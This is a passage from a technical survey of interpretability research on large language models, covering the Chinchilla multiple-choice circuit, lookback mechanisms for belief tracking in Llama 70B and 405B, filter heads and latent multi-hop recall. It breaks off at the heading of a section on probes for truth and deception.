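To check the list, the researchers took two questions with different right answers, ran the model on the first, and replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs on the second. The model then mostly gave the second question's letter, and the patch recovered most of the loss and accuracy. This is a strong result, since every other component still had its own input from the first question. It shows that the answer reaches the output through these 45 components, but not how the model arrives at it, because the patch copies an answer that earlier layers have already worked out.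 The result also can't be compared with the 87% for GPT-2 small to judge which explanation is more complete, because Wang and colleagues used a different test, in which they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages.

The total effects of single components are harder to interpret. The team patched one component at a time and measured how much the logit of the second question's letter rose. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. This may be because later layers weaken logits that are too strong, or because mixing activations from two prompts disturbs the model; the team did not determine which. Total effects also varied widely from prompt to prompt. Surprisingly, when B was the right answer, almost all 45 components had a negative total effect, meaning that patching one of them in made B less likely.

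Lieberum and colleagues cannot explain this, but they suspect backup behaviour like that of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. If so, the effect of a single patch would mostly reflect how the rest of the model compensates, while patching all 45 components at once leaves less of the model able to compensate. The team considered using total effects to remove false positives from the list but gave up because the figures were so erratic. The list may therefore include components whose contribution later layers cancel out.

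Head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) had a small direct effect but a very large total effect. This pattern is expected of a head that works through later heads, and it led the team to an earlier part of the circuit.

### From the text of an option to its letter

The researchers classified the heads by which positions each one reads from at the last token. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector, because a head may attend strongly to a position whose value vector is close to zero and copy almost nothing from it. The output heads fell into four rough groups.

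Correct-letter heads attend to the label of the right option, such as the C in "(C)". Single-letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option is right, and uniform heads spread their attention about evenly over the four labels. Amplification heads are late in the network and attend to the last few tokens, where they may strengthen a signal that is already present. The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. Most of the 13 MLPs are also specialised, raising the scores of one or two particular letters when these are correct and doing little for the other letters, or even lowering their scores.

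Each option's label, such as "(A)", comes before the option's text. Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so the activations at the label cannot depend on whether that text is right. A single-letter head that reads only its label therefore cannot by itself implement a general procedure for finding the right answer. D is the exception, because by then the model has processed the other three options and could choose D by elimination.

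The output heads read the letter from the labels themselves, rather than from a copy of the letter at the end of the right option. Each label comes before the text of its option, so it cannot record whether that option is right. Information about the right option therefore has to come mainly from the query, which the head computes at the last token. A label can still record whether an earlier option was right, and the team thinks that one head, L30 H45, may use this.

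The researchers traced where the query gets its information by patching the direct link from each earlier component to the correct-letter heads and measuring how attention to the correct and incorrect letters changed. L24 H18 had the most consistent effect. This head, L19 H51 and L26 H20 all attend from the last token of the prompt to the end of the correct option's text, and the team calls them content gatherers. They sometimes split their attention between the ends of several options, which would be expected if the model is uncertain. Three other heads with strong effects attend to the last two tokens and may clean up the signal.

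Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and lists Rome, Madrid, Paris and Berlin as options A to D. At the last token, head L24 H18 attends to the end of "Paris" and copies information from there into the residual stream. The correct-letter head L40 H62, which has the largest direct effect of any head, then computes a query from this stream. The query matches the key at label C, so the head copies the value from that position and raises the logit of C. The value contains the letter's identity because a diffuse set of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, built it up at the label. These MLPs behave the same way whichever option is right.

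Some of these steps have stronger evidence than others. The joint patching test supports the role of the output heads, and patching single links supports the connection from L24 H18 to the correct-letter heads. Lieberum and colleagues call their work on everything before the output heads preliminary, and the role of the amplification heads is a guess based on their position and attention. How the content gatherers find the right text is unknown. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that these heads use a compressed form of the question as their query, which matches the option with the most similar content.

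The team found that Chinchilla uses largely the same components, including the same correct-letter heads, to answer the questions about word fragments. The circuit therefore does not depend on MMLU's subject matter, but it may depend on the layout and the four letters, which are the same in both tests.

### Queries and keys in three dimensions

Earlier circuit studies had mostly identified which components pass information to which others, and less often what that information is. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know what the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads represent, so that they could predict how the heads would behave on new kinds of prompt. They hoped to find a small part of each query and key vector that accounts for the heads' behavior.

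They collected the queries at the last token and the keys at the four labels for 1,024 prompts and split each vector into its mean over the dataset and a deviation from the mean:

q = q̄ + q′ and k = k̄ + k′

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

The first two terms are the same for all four labels, so they cannot affect which one the model picks. The third uses the average query, and the team found no significant information in it about the right answer. The selection depends on the last term, the match between the two deviations.

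The researchers pooled the deviations of queries and keys and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first three of the 128 directions captured 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the head. Keeping only these three hardly changed the heads' direct effect. Patching in an attention pattern computed from the three directions also changed the model's output as much as patching in one computed from all 128. In L40 H62, the keys form four tight clusters, one per label, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries point towards the matching corners but are more scattered, perhaps because they reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer.

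Going from 128 dimensions to three sounds like a discovery about the model, but simple geometry accounts for most of it. Every prompt contains all four labels, so the centres of the four key clusters, measured from the overall mean, add up to zero:

c_A + c_B + c_C + c_D = 0

Any one of the four centres follows from the other three, so together they span at most three dimensions. Parts of the query outside this space cannot change which cluster it matches best. One dimension would be too few, because if the four centres lay on a line, the product of query and key would always be largest at one of the two ends, and the head could never select the labels in between. A head that uses such clusters to pick among four labels must therefore use two or three dimensions.

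The experiment showed that the variation within the clusters, which makes up most of the rest of the variance, hardly affects the answer. In effect, the head treats every first label as the same point, whatever the question. The experiment does not reveal what the points stand for. The clusters could represent "first item" to "fourth item", the letters A to D, or any other set of four distinct codes, since all of these would fit into three dimensions. The tetrahedral arrangement slightly favours a code without a built-in order, because the corners of a regular tetrahedron are all equally far apart. However, the actual tetrahedra are not regular, since in every correct-letter head the clusters of at least two letters overlap noticeably in direction.

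### New separators, letters and numbers

When the labels are A, B, C and D, the second item is always B, so these prompts can't show whether the code is for position or for letters. The researchers guessed that the three dimensions represent "Nth item in a list" and altered the prompts to test this. They kept the three directions from the original prompts and checked how well the heads worked on the altered prompts.

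Replacing the line breaks between options with periods or semicolons did no harm, and neither did removing the introductory sentence, so the code does not depend on the exact layout. The prompts also differ in length and have their labels at different positions, which partly rules out that the heads match a token's distance or position in the text.

With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. They therefore represent some information that applies to any letters and some that is specific to A, B, C and D. Consistent with this, the keys and queries of L40 H62 for most altered prompts point in roughly the original directions but lie closer to the mean.

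The shorter vectors matter because attention scores are products of queries and keys. Suppose the right label scores 4 higher than each of the other three. The softmax then gives it about 95% of the attention on the labels. If the deviations in both the query and the keys shrink by half, the lead falls to 1 and the right label gets only 48%. A head can therefore have the right directions for a general code and still not clearly select the right label.

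Labelling the options 1 to 4 had a more drastic effect. Chinchilla does poorly with these labels even without any intervention, and the correct-letter heads seem to contribute nothing. The values at the numbers looked intact, but the heads barely attended to them. This comparison is less controlled than the one with letters, because the team had to change the format of the labels and the end of the prompt and count several spellings of each number as correct. Still, if the heads used a fully general code for position, it should have worked with numbers, which are the most common way to mark the Nth item in a list.

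These results only partly fit the pseudocode with which Lieberum and colleagues summarise a correct-letter head. In the pseudocode, the keys are the item numbers of the labels and the query is the item number of the right answer. The head picks the label where the two match best, reads the token there and raises its logit. This procedure works for A to D, partly for other letters and not for numbers, although the variable names suggest that it would work for any labels. For a list labelled 1, 2, C and D, the pseudocode gives a definite prediction, but the head's actual behaviour would depend on the lengths and angles of vectors that the pseudocode omits. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that such code may be enough for a rough account of how a circuit works, but that a more exact account needs the linear algebra itself.

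### Gaps in the circuit and the question of messiness

The study does not cover the earlier steps, in which the model recalls the relevant facts, compares them with the options and gathers each option's content at its final token. The researchers also treated each MLP as one unit, so they could show that an MLP favours B, but not which of its tens of thousands of neurons are responsible. The single-letter heads might together carry out a general procedure that none of them could carry out alone, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not examine what the 45 components do in ordinary text, where they probably have other functions.

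Nanda, a co-author, described the work on the forum LessWrong as a "many month manual slog". The standard methods still worked at 70 billion parameters, but they required much engineering, and the features turned out to be messy. Nanda guessed that features are messy at all scales, in which case researchers can study the mess in small models, where experiments are much faster. The Chinchilla study cannot confirm this guess, because none of the smaller Chinchilla models it tested could do the task, so there was no small circuit for comparison.

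Commenters discussed why the correct-letter heads use a messy, mixed code. One asked whether it would become cleaner if the model trained until its loss stopped falling. A reply argued that messiness is inherent, because a model can use "second item", "labelled B" and "comes after one wrong answer" at the same time, and nothing pushes it to rely on only one of them. A member of the team saw some hope in evidence that representations become cleaner late in training, but thought that the training data would also have to vary the labels. If the second option is always B, training does not reward the model for distinguishing "look for B" from "look for the second choice", so on this view the mixed code is a result of the training data.

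### Multiple choice in other models

Later studies examined the same skill in open models, most of them much smaller. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) analysed Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. To separate letter-picking from knowledge, they used questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours. They then took pairs of prompts that give the right answer different letters and patched the last token's activation from one prompt into the other, layer by layer.

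In Olmo, a single attention head switched the answer at layer 24 of 32. Later layers then raised the logit of the chosen letter, again mainly through a few heads. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably affected any answer letter, which agrees with the small share of components found in Chinchilla. However, Olmo's MLPs raise all the answer letters together without favouring any, whereas most of Chinchilla's 13 MLPs favour particular letters.

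When the labels were the random letters Q, Z, R and X, two of the three models, Olmo and Qwen, gave some probability in their middle layers to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt as labels. They switched abruptly to the right letters only at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. The models seem to have a default letter for each place in the list and to correct it afterwards. This resembles the finding in Chinchilla that part of the code is specific to A to D. Qwen trained on far more text per parameter than Chinchilla did, so longer training does not necessarily remove this dependence on particular letters. With the labels 1 to 4, on which Chinchilla failed, the probabilities of A to D stayed negligible.

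*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests the "Nth item" idea more directly. The hypothesis is that a model first computes the position of the right option and then fetches the label at that position. Suppose the labels in one prompt are K, R, T and W and the second option is right, while the labels in another are B, H, N and Y and the fourth is right. Transferring only the position from the second prompt to the first should make the model answer W, the fourth label in the first prompt, whereas transferring the letter should make it answer Y.

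Mueller and colleagues trained a search method to find the part of the activation vector that behaves like the position. In the best layer of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, swapping this part gave the predicted label in 91% to 100% of cases. For the letter, the range was 95% to 100%. A search trained on the hypothesis tends to find support for it, and there were only about 100 examples. But swapping the whole vector, which requires no search, also gave the label predicted for the position in 68% to 99% of cases in the best layer. Because the pairs included randomised letters, this is better evidence for a general position code than the Chinchilla study provides. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters and the questions were about colours. The figures for school-level science questions were somewhat lower.

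The Olmo experiments and most of the work on Chinchilla focus on the last token. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked at earlier positions in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes on science questions to predict the model's answer from the activations after the last option and from those in the "Answer: (" that follows. To see what the probes had learned, they reassigned the letters while leaving the options in place. Right after the last option, the probes could still predict the position of the chosen option but not its letter, while close to the answer the reverse was true.

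So the position of the winner is readable before the model reaches the word "Answer", but the model does not necessarily use it there. When Wong and colleagues patched the directions found by these probes, the effect on the answer was negligible right after the last option and large only at the final bracket. Patching had more effect at an early position with a different probe, which predicts from the line break after an option whether that option is right. When the researchers changed the activations at these line breaks along that probe's direction, so that a wrong option read as correct and the right one as wrong, the answer shifted towards the wrong option's letter. The change recovered 75% to 87% of the difference in that letter's logit in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen.

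This suggests that the content gatherers in Chinchilla might pick up a mark for "correct" or "incorrect" at the end of each option. A head at the last token could then find the right option by attending to the mark, without comparing the question with every option itself. Nobody has tested this in Chinchilla, and the two models in which it works are less than an eighth of its size.

Of these later studies, only *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) reaches 70 billion parameters. It covers 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including several versions of Llama 70B. For each attention head, the researchers multiplied the query at the last token by the key at the line break after each option, leaving out the part of the computation that depends on the distance between tokens. The option with the highest product counts as the head's answer. They chose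 the best head using 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

In every model, some heads in the middle layers did well by this measure, often better than the model's own output. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 73.8% on MMLU, while its best head scored 79.4%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, the model scored 74.7% and its best head 86.7%. In Llama 3 70B, however, the best head was about level with the model on both tests. The cases where a head beat the model fit the division into two steps, because a model can identify the right option in its middle layers and still output the wrong letter.

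These heads attend from the last token to the end of an option, as the content gatherers in Chinchilla do. This is fairly good evidence that Llama 70B has a similar step, although it rests on queries and keys alone. Tulchinskii and colleagues report disabling the heads only in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced accuracy almost to chance. In two further-trained models, disabling the same number of random heads sometimes did comparable damage, so the effect was less specific to the chosen heads. They also found that attention to the option labels is almost useless for finding the answer unless the prompt contains solved examples. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads use the labels without such examples, so this part of the circuit may not carry over to Llama.

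### Scale or training data

Lieberum and colleagues chose the task partly because only their largest model could do it. They thought the smaller models probably failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently difficult. Results from later models support this explanation. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 2B answered 100% of the colour questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 92%. Qwen 2.5 0.5B has a fourteenth of the parameters of Chinchilla 7B, which could not find a word fragment named in the question. GPT-2 small got 6%. It could score below the 25% expected from guessing among the four letters because the models could output any token.

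In tests by Tulchinskii and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B scored 43.8% on MMLU with five solved examples, even though they had added two wrong options to every question. Chinchilla 7B, a model of the same size, scored 26%. Without examples, LLaMA-2-7B's score fell to 26.7%. Yet on questions that ask for a given word, which are much like those about word fragments, its best single head picked the right option 99.5% of the time without examples. A model of 7 billion parameters can therefore be able to choose an option internally but fail to produce its letter until the prompt shows the format.

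A model can also gain this skill through more training, without getting larger. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested checkpoints of Olmo 7B on the colour questions and found that accuracy jumped from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The model still did poorly on harder benchmarks at that point.

None of these comparisons fully isolates the cause. LLaMA-2-7B and Chinchilla 7B differ in both the amount and the content of their training text. The Olmo checkpoints show that more training was enough to produce the skill, but not which texts mattered. Settling the question would require training models of the same size on equal amounts of text containing different numbers of multiple-choice questions. Half a billion parameters are clearly enough for the skill, so the Chinchilla study shows that the methods work on a 70-billion-parameter model, but not what they would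 reveal about a behaviour that only a large model can have.

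## How Llama 70B and 405B track what characters believe

Most small models are bad at stating what the characters in a story believe. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama 3 70B does it, then repeated most of their tests on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. These three models cover a 29-fold range of size, whereas Lieberum and colleagues had only one Chinchilla model that could do their task.

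Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others think. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Language models pass some tests of this kind and fail others. Their answers alone do not show whether they follow a systematic procedure or rely on word associations.

### The stories and the choice of models

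The team wrote its own set of stories, CausalToM. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the prompt's instructions, a character has a belief about a container only after filling it or seeing it filled, and otherwise the answer is "unknown". Bob therefore believes the bottle contains beer and has no belief about the cup. In a second version, extra sentences state whether each character can observe the other. If Bob can observe Carla, the correct answer about his belief about the cup becomes "coffee".

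These stories are simpler than the one about Sally. A character may lack a belief but never holds a false one, because nobody changes a container that someone else has filled. The team kept the stories simple because patching requires pairs of stories that differ in one respect. In BigToM, an existing benchmark, changing one detail can make the rest of the story incoherent. For example, one story involves a gate that releases floodwater, and it makes no sense if the gate stays closed.

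The table shows the accuracy of some of the instruction-tuned models the team considered, averaged over ten runs of 100 stories.

| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 81% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% |
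| Llama 3.1 405B | 88% | 97% |

The team studied the three models that scored above 80% in both columns. Size clearly helps within the Llama family, but Qwen2.5 14B outscores models twice its size, and the two 8B Llama models' scores differ widely. Llama 3 70B predates Llama 3.3 70B and also has 80 layers.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Prakash and colleagues first wrote their hypothesis as a short program with variables, such as whether the answer is the first or the second drink in the story. They then tested whether activations in the language model play the same roles as these variables. In each test they took an original story and a counterfactual one, copied an activation from the counterfactual run into the original run, and made the matching change in the program. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of story pairs for which the model and the program then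 give the same answer:

IIA = pairs with the same answer from the patched model and the changed program / all pairs

Each test used 80 pairs of stories about which the model answers correctly without intervention. A high IIA is very unlikely to arise by chance, because the model can output any token. However, each story mentions only two drinks, so a patch that merely disrupts the model might make it output the wrong one. This makes it important that the team also ran a test in which the program predicts no change.

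Patching a whole residual-stream vector copies everything the model has stored at that position. To isolate one variable, the researchers looked for a small subspace that carries it. They applied singular value decomposition to activations from 500 stories and trained a mask that keeps as few of the resulting directions as possible while still producing the predicted answer. They then patched only that part:

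h_new = P·h_c + (I − P)·h_o

Here h_o is the vector from the original run, h_c is the vector from the counterfactual run, and P is the projection onto the chosen directions. I is the identity matrix, so the second term keeps the part of the original vector outside the subspace.

### One story, layer by layer

The program relies on ordering IDs, which encode whether a character, object or drink is the first or second of its kind in the story, regardless of its name. Bob, the bottle and beer have the ID for "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee have the ID for "second".

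The model uses these IDs in what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It places copies of the same information at two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, is stored with a payload of other information that may be useful later. The copy at the later token is called the pointer. An attention head at the later token computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. When the pointer matches an address, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one. This suits a model that reads left to right, because it has to process the story before it reaches the question.

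Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama 3 70B, the answer takes shape as follows:

- **Layers 20 to 34:** The residual streams at "Bob", "bottle", "Carla" and "cup" carry the ordering IDs of these characters and objects.
- **Layers 33 to 38:** The token "coffee" holds copies of the IDs of Carla and the cup, which form an address, and its own ID, "second drink", as the payload. The token "beer" holds the same information for Bob, the bottle and the first drink.
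- **By layer 34:** The IDs of Carla and the cup have also travelled through the question to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". There they serve as a pointer that matches the address at "coffee", so the last token receives "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
- **Layers 34 to 52:** The last token holds the ID of the right drink but not yet the word "coffee".
- **Layers 52 to 56:** That ID serves as a new pointer. It leads back to "coffee", and this time the model copies the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

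If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer combines the first character with the second object and matches neither address. The language model answers "unknown", as instructed, but the program specifies no output for this case, so the mechanism as described does not explain how the model gets from a failed match to that answer.

To test the binding step, the team reversed the order of the two sentences in the counterfactual story. It then replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors at the same words in the reversed story. This swapped the two words' IDs without changing the words. For a question about Carla and the cup, the program now predicts "beer", and the model gave that answer most often when the team patched layers 33 to 38.

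In another test, the team swapped the IDs at the character and object tokens while holding the activations at the drinks fixed. This changed the pointer but not the addresses, and the answer switched to the other drink. When they let the drink activations change too, the pointer and addresses changed together and the answer mostly stayed the same, as the program predicts. A patch that only confused the model would probably have caused errors in both cases.

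### An answer that is right for neither story

The clearest evidence for the pointer comes from patching the last token. The original is the story above, with the question about Carla and the cup, so the right answer is "coffee". In the counterfactual, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with another new drink, so the right answer to the same question is "tea".

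When the team copied the last token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because by that point the vector contains the answer itself. When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to the original question and does not appear in the counterfactual story.

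The ordering IDs explain this result. Carla's drink comes first in the counterfactual, so the vector contains "first drink", which is beer in the original story. If the vector had contained the word "tea", the model should have answered "tea", and if it had contained "the drink that belongs to Carla", the answer should have remained "coffee". Patching only the subspace had the same effect as patching the whole vector, so a small part of the vector is enough to carry the pointer in Llama 3 70B.

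### When one character can see the other

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for stories with sentences that describe who can observe whom. The model creates a visibility ID at such a sentence. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to later tokens as a pointer, which the model uses to retrieve information about the observed character.

In this test's counterfactual, a character who could not observe the other now can, which should change the answer from "unknown" to a drink. Patching only the visibility sentence produced this change in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens produced it after layer 31. Neither patch worked alone between these ranges, but patching both sets of tokens together worked from layer 10 onwards.

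The team explains the gap by noting that a single patch changes either the address or the pointer, so the two no longer match. The gap fits a lookback, but the evidence for this lookback is weaker than for the other two. The joint patch replaces nearly all the activations that depend on visibility, so it would probably work under other mechanisms too. A gradual transfer of information over several layers could also leave a gap.

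It is also unclear what the visibility lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it is the ordering ID of the observed character, which the model could use to find that character's drink. To investigate, they blocked attention heads at the second visibility sentence from reading earlier sentences, then restored access one layer at a time. When they restored access only after layer 15, the visibility patch still had a weak effect, although the character IDs are in place by then. The model therefore seems to draw something more from the earlier text at this sentence, but the stories have only two characters, which is too few to determine exactly what.

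### The repeat on Llama 3.1 405B

Prakash and colleagues repeated the main patching tests on Llama 3.1 405B, again with 80 pairs per test. The tests covered the IDs at the characters and objects, the binding at the drinks, the pointers in the question, the answer lookback and the visibility lookback. The researchers ran the model through NDIF with 8-bit weights and patched whole residual vectors. The results for both Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B matched the mechanism in Llama 3 70B.

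The team lacked the compute to run the subspace tests on either model. The pointer test does not need them, because patching a whole vector can still produce the telltale wrong answer, so there is good evidence that the 405-billion-parameter model uses order to find the drink. The team has not tested whether that model keeps the ordering IDs in a small subspace, separate from everything else at the same token.

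This is stronger evidence that the mechanism carries over to larger models than a successful probe or a similar attention pattern would be. But IIA measures one step at a time, on stories the model already gets right. Unlike the 87% figure for the circuit in GPT-2 small, it does not measure what share of the behaviour the whole mechanism explains. The study also provides less evidence than the Chinchilla study about which attention heads are responsible. The team compared the subspaces with every head's weights and found that heads in later layers fit the answer lookback best, but it did not isolate a set of heads and test it.

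### Other stories and more characters

The researchers also tested Llama 3 70B on BigToM, whose stories are more varied and include false beliefs. They could not repeat every experiment on this dataset, but those they could run gave similar layer ranges.

| Patching test in Llama 3 70B | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Last token holds the pointer to the answer | layers 34–52 | layers 33–51 |
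| Last token holds the answer itself | after layer 56 | after layer 59 |
| Patching the visibility sentence alone works | layers 10–23 | up to layer 17 |
| Patching later tokens alone works | after layer 31 | after layer 26 |

However, the subspaces differ significantly between the two sets of stories, even where they seem to hold the same kind of information. Researchers therefore cannot simply reuse the projection that finds the pointer in CausalToM to read it in BigToM.

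Research on smaller models suggests a possible explanation. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that give several facts about each person, such as where Sean was born and where he lives now. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activations form a rough grid, with the order of the people along one axis and the order of the relations along the other. A projection fitted to texts on one subject often read the grid poorly in texts on another, but it worked much better after the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two subjects. If Llama 3 70B works similarly, such a shift could explain part of the mismatch with BigToM, but neither team tested this at 70 billion parameters.

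When a third character, object and drink were added, the three models could still solve the version without visibility sentences, but none of them reliably solved the version with them. The team checked the mechanism with three characters only in Qwen2.5 14B and only on the version without visibility sentences, and again found the binding and answer lookbacks.

### From binding IDs to a mixture of mechanisms

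The idea of ordering IDs comes from research on small models. Feng and Steinhardt called the vectors that tie an entity to its attribute "binding IDs". Prakash and colleagues use the term "ordering IDs" because Dai, Heinzerling and Inui later found that these vectors reflect order in the text. Studies of entity tracking, including an earlier paper by Prakash, also found a small set of attention heads that use an entity's position to retrieve its attribute.

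Experiments on Llama 3 70B confirmed that such IDs exist in a much larger model and that changing them changes the model's answers. The new finding is how the model gets from the story to the answer. The IDs of a character and an object together select a drink, and the model retrieves the drink's ID before the word itself. Qwen2.5 14B uses the same process, so the process does not require 70 billion parameters.

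Two or three items are an easy case for a code based on order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 in nine models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Their method can be explained with a shorter list:

- **Original:** Ann likes ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. The question is what Tim likes.
- **Counterfactual:** Joe likes ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea. The question is what Ann likes.

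The researchers copied the last token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. If the vector points to the second item, the model should answer "jam". Under what they call the lexical mechanism, the vector points to whatever belongs to Ann, and the answer should be "ale". Under the reflexive mechanism, it points directly to the word "pie", and the answer should be "pie".

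All three occurred. Order was the main influence on answers about items at the beginning and end of long lists, but in Gemma 2 2B it accounted for only about 20% of answers about items in the middle of a 20-item list. Many of the other answers were items close to the predicted position, which suggests that the model tracked position only roughly. The two 70-billion-class models showed the same overall pattern, although order had a stronger effect in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

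For Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, the team also fitted a formula for the score of each item i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The numbers i_P, i_L and i_R are the list positions that the three mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and it is wider when i_P is in the middle of the list. A bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w set the strength of each mechanism. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the model's probabilities, the formula scored 0.95 in Gemma. A version that used only order and put all the weight on one position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all items as equally likely.

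Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that Prakash and colleagues tested only short contexts and only questions about the last item in each group. The belief mechanism is well supported under those conditions, but Llama 3 70B would probably need more than ordering IDs to track the beliefs of 20 characters.

Much of the detailed work on how models refer to entities still uses small models. For example, *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) traces the choice between singular and plural pronouns in GPT-2 medium and two Qwen3 models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

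### Filter heads in Llama 3.3 70B

A lookback finds an item by its place in the story or by the item it is paired with. A model can also search for an item by its meaning, for example by finding the fruit in a list. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports that some attention heads in Llama 3.3 70B have queries that represent the search condition.

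The experiment used two prompts with different lists. The first asked for a fruit and the second for a vehicle. The researchers copied the queries of selected attention heads at the end of the first prompt into the second, and the model then named the fruit in the second list. Patching a single head often had too little effect, partly because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore trained a mask to choose a set of heads that work together. The mask selected 79 of the model's 5,120 heads, about 1.5%.

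With these heads patched, the model ranked the predicted item first in 86% of cases. The same heads worked almost as well for finding a person by profession (84%), less well by nationality (50%), and hardly at all for finding a rhyme (4%). When the team stopped the 79 heads from reading the list, accuracy on questions the model normally answers correctly fell to 22.5%. Disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%. Counting matching items depended far less on such heads. Accuracy was still 90% after the team disabled the 64 heads it had found for counting.

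All this applies when the question comes after the list. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads and store a "match" mark there. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations at every item with activations for the same word in a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% with the question first but stayed at 96% with the question last. When they transferred the mark to a wrong item, the model tended to choose that item.

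Multiple-choice prompts usually put the question first, so the result is evidence in a 70-billion-parameter model for the kind of mark that Wong and colleagues found at the end of answer options in much smaller models. It also suggests caution about the belief study, because CausalToM puts the question after the story. If the question came first, Llama might work out some of the answer while reading instead of relying on lookbacks.

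Sen Sharma and colleagues also found traces of information about the order of items. When they patched whole vectors in the middle layers, the score rose for the item in the same list position as the original answer, but it rose more for the item with the right meaning. The model can therefore search by position and by meaning at the same time. This task and the heads' basic function probably don't require a very large model, since Llama 3.1 8B found the right object 98% of the time and the team reports similar heads in Gemma 2 27B.

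### Recalling two facts in a row

In the belief stories and lists, the prompt contains everything the model needs. But to complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the model has to recall from training both that the singer is Stevie Wonder and who his mother is. Researchers call this latent multi-hop recall because the model has to identify Stevie Wonder without writing his name.

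Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To test the first reasoning step, they converted the residual stream at the end of the song title into token probabilities and checked whether "Stevie" was more likely than with a different song. It was in up to 71% of cases in the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the layer, and more often in the larger models.

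For the second step, the researchers strengthened the internal signal for the singer and checked whether the output moved closer to the model's answer about Stevie Wonder's mother. This happened in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Both steps worked together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Larger models were better at identifying the person in the middle, but this improvement did not extend to using that person to find the answer.

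Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined the layers at which each entity appears in models including Llama 3 8B and 70B. They inserted a residual-stream vector into a separate prompt that makes the model describe the entity the vector represents. For questions that Llama 3 70B answered correctly, this method revealed the middle entity at the end of the first description in 63% of cases, first at layer 27 on average, and the final answer at the last token in 86% of cases, first at layer 31.

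The model gets some questions wrong even though it knows both facts separately. The researchers suspected that the first step sometimes finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the knowledge needed for the second. They copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model more layers to work with. For up to 66% of the failures, depending on the model, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This supports the explanation, but the figure uses the best choice of layers for each question, and picking that choice requires knowing the answer.

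The order of the two steps is also less certain than this account suggests. In Llama 3 70B, the final answer became readable at the last token before the middle entity did, which first became readable there around layer 35 on average. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they do not prove that the steps run in reverse. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports a much larger reversal in a Llama 3 model on questions that combine four facts. On average, the final answer first became readable at the last token around layer 4, and the first intermediate entity around layer 19.

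## Linear probes for truth, deception and test awareness at 70B and above

The belief-tracking experiments were designed to find the variables behind one task, but other researchers look for general properties in a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true, whether the model is lying or whether the prompt is a test. They mainly use linear probes, which take little compute even on a large model because they require only recorded activations and labels.

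### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

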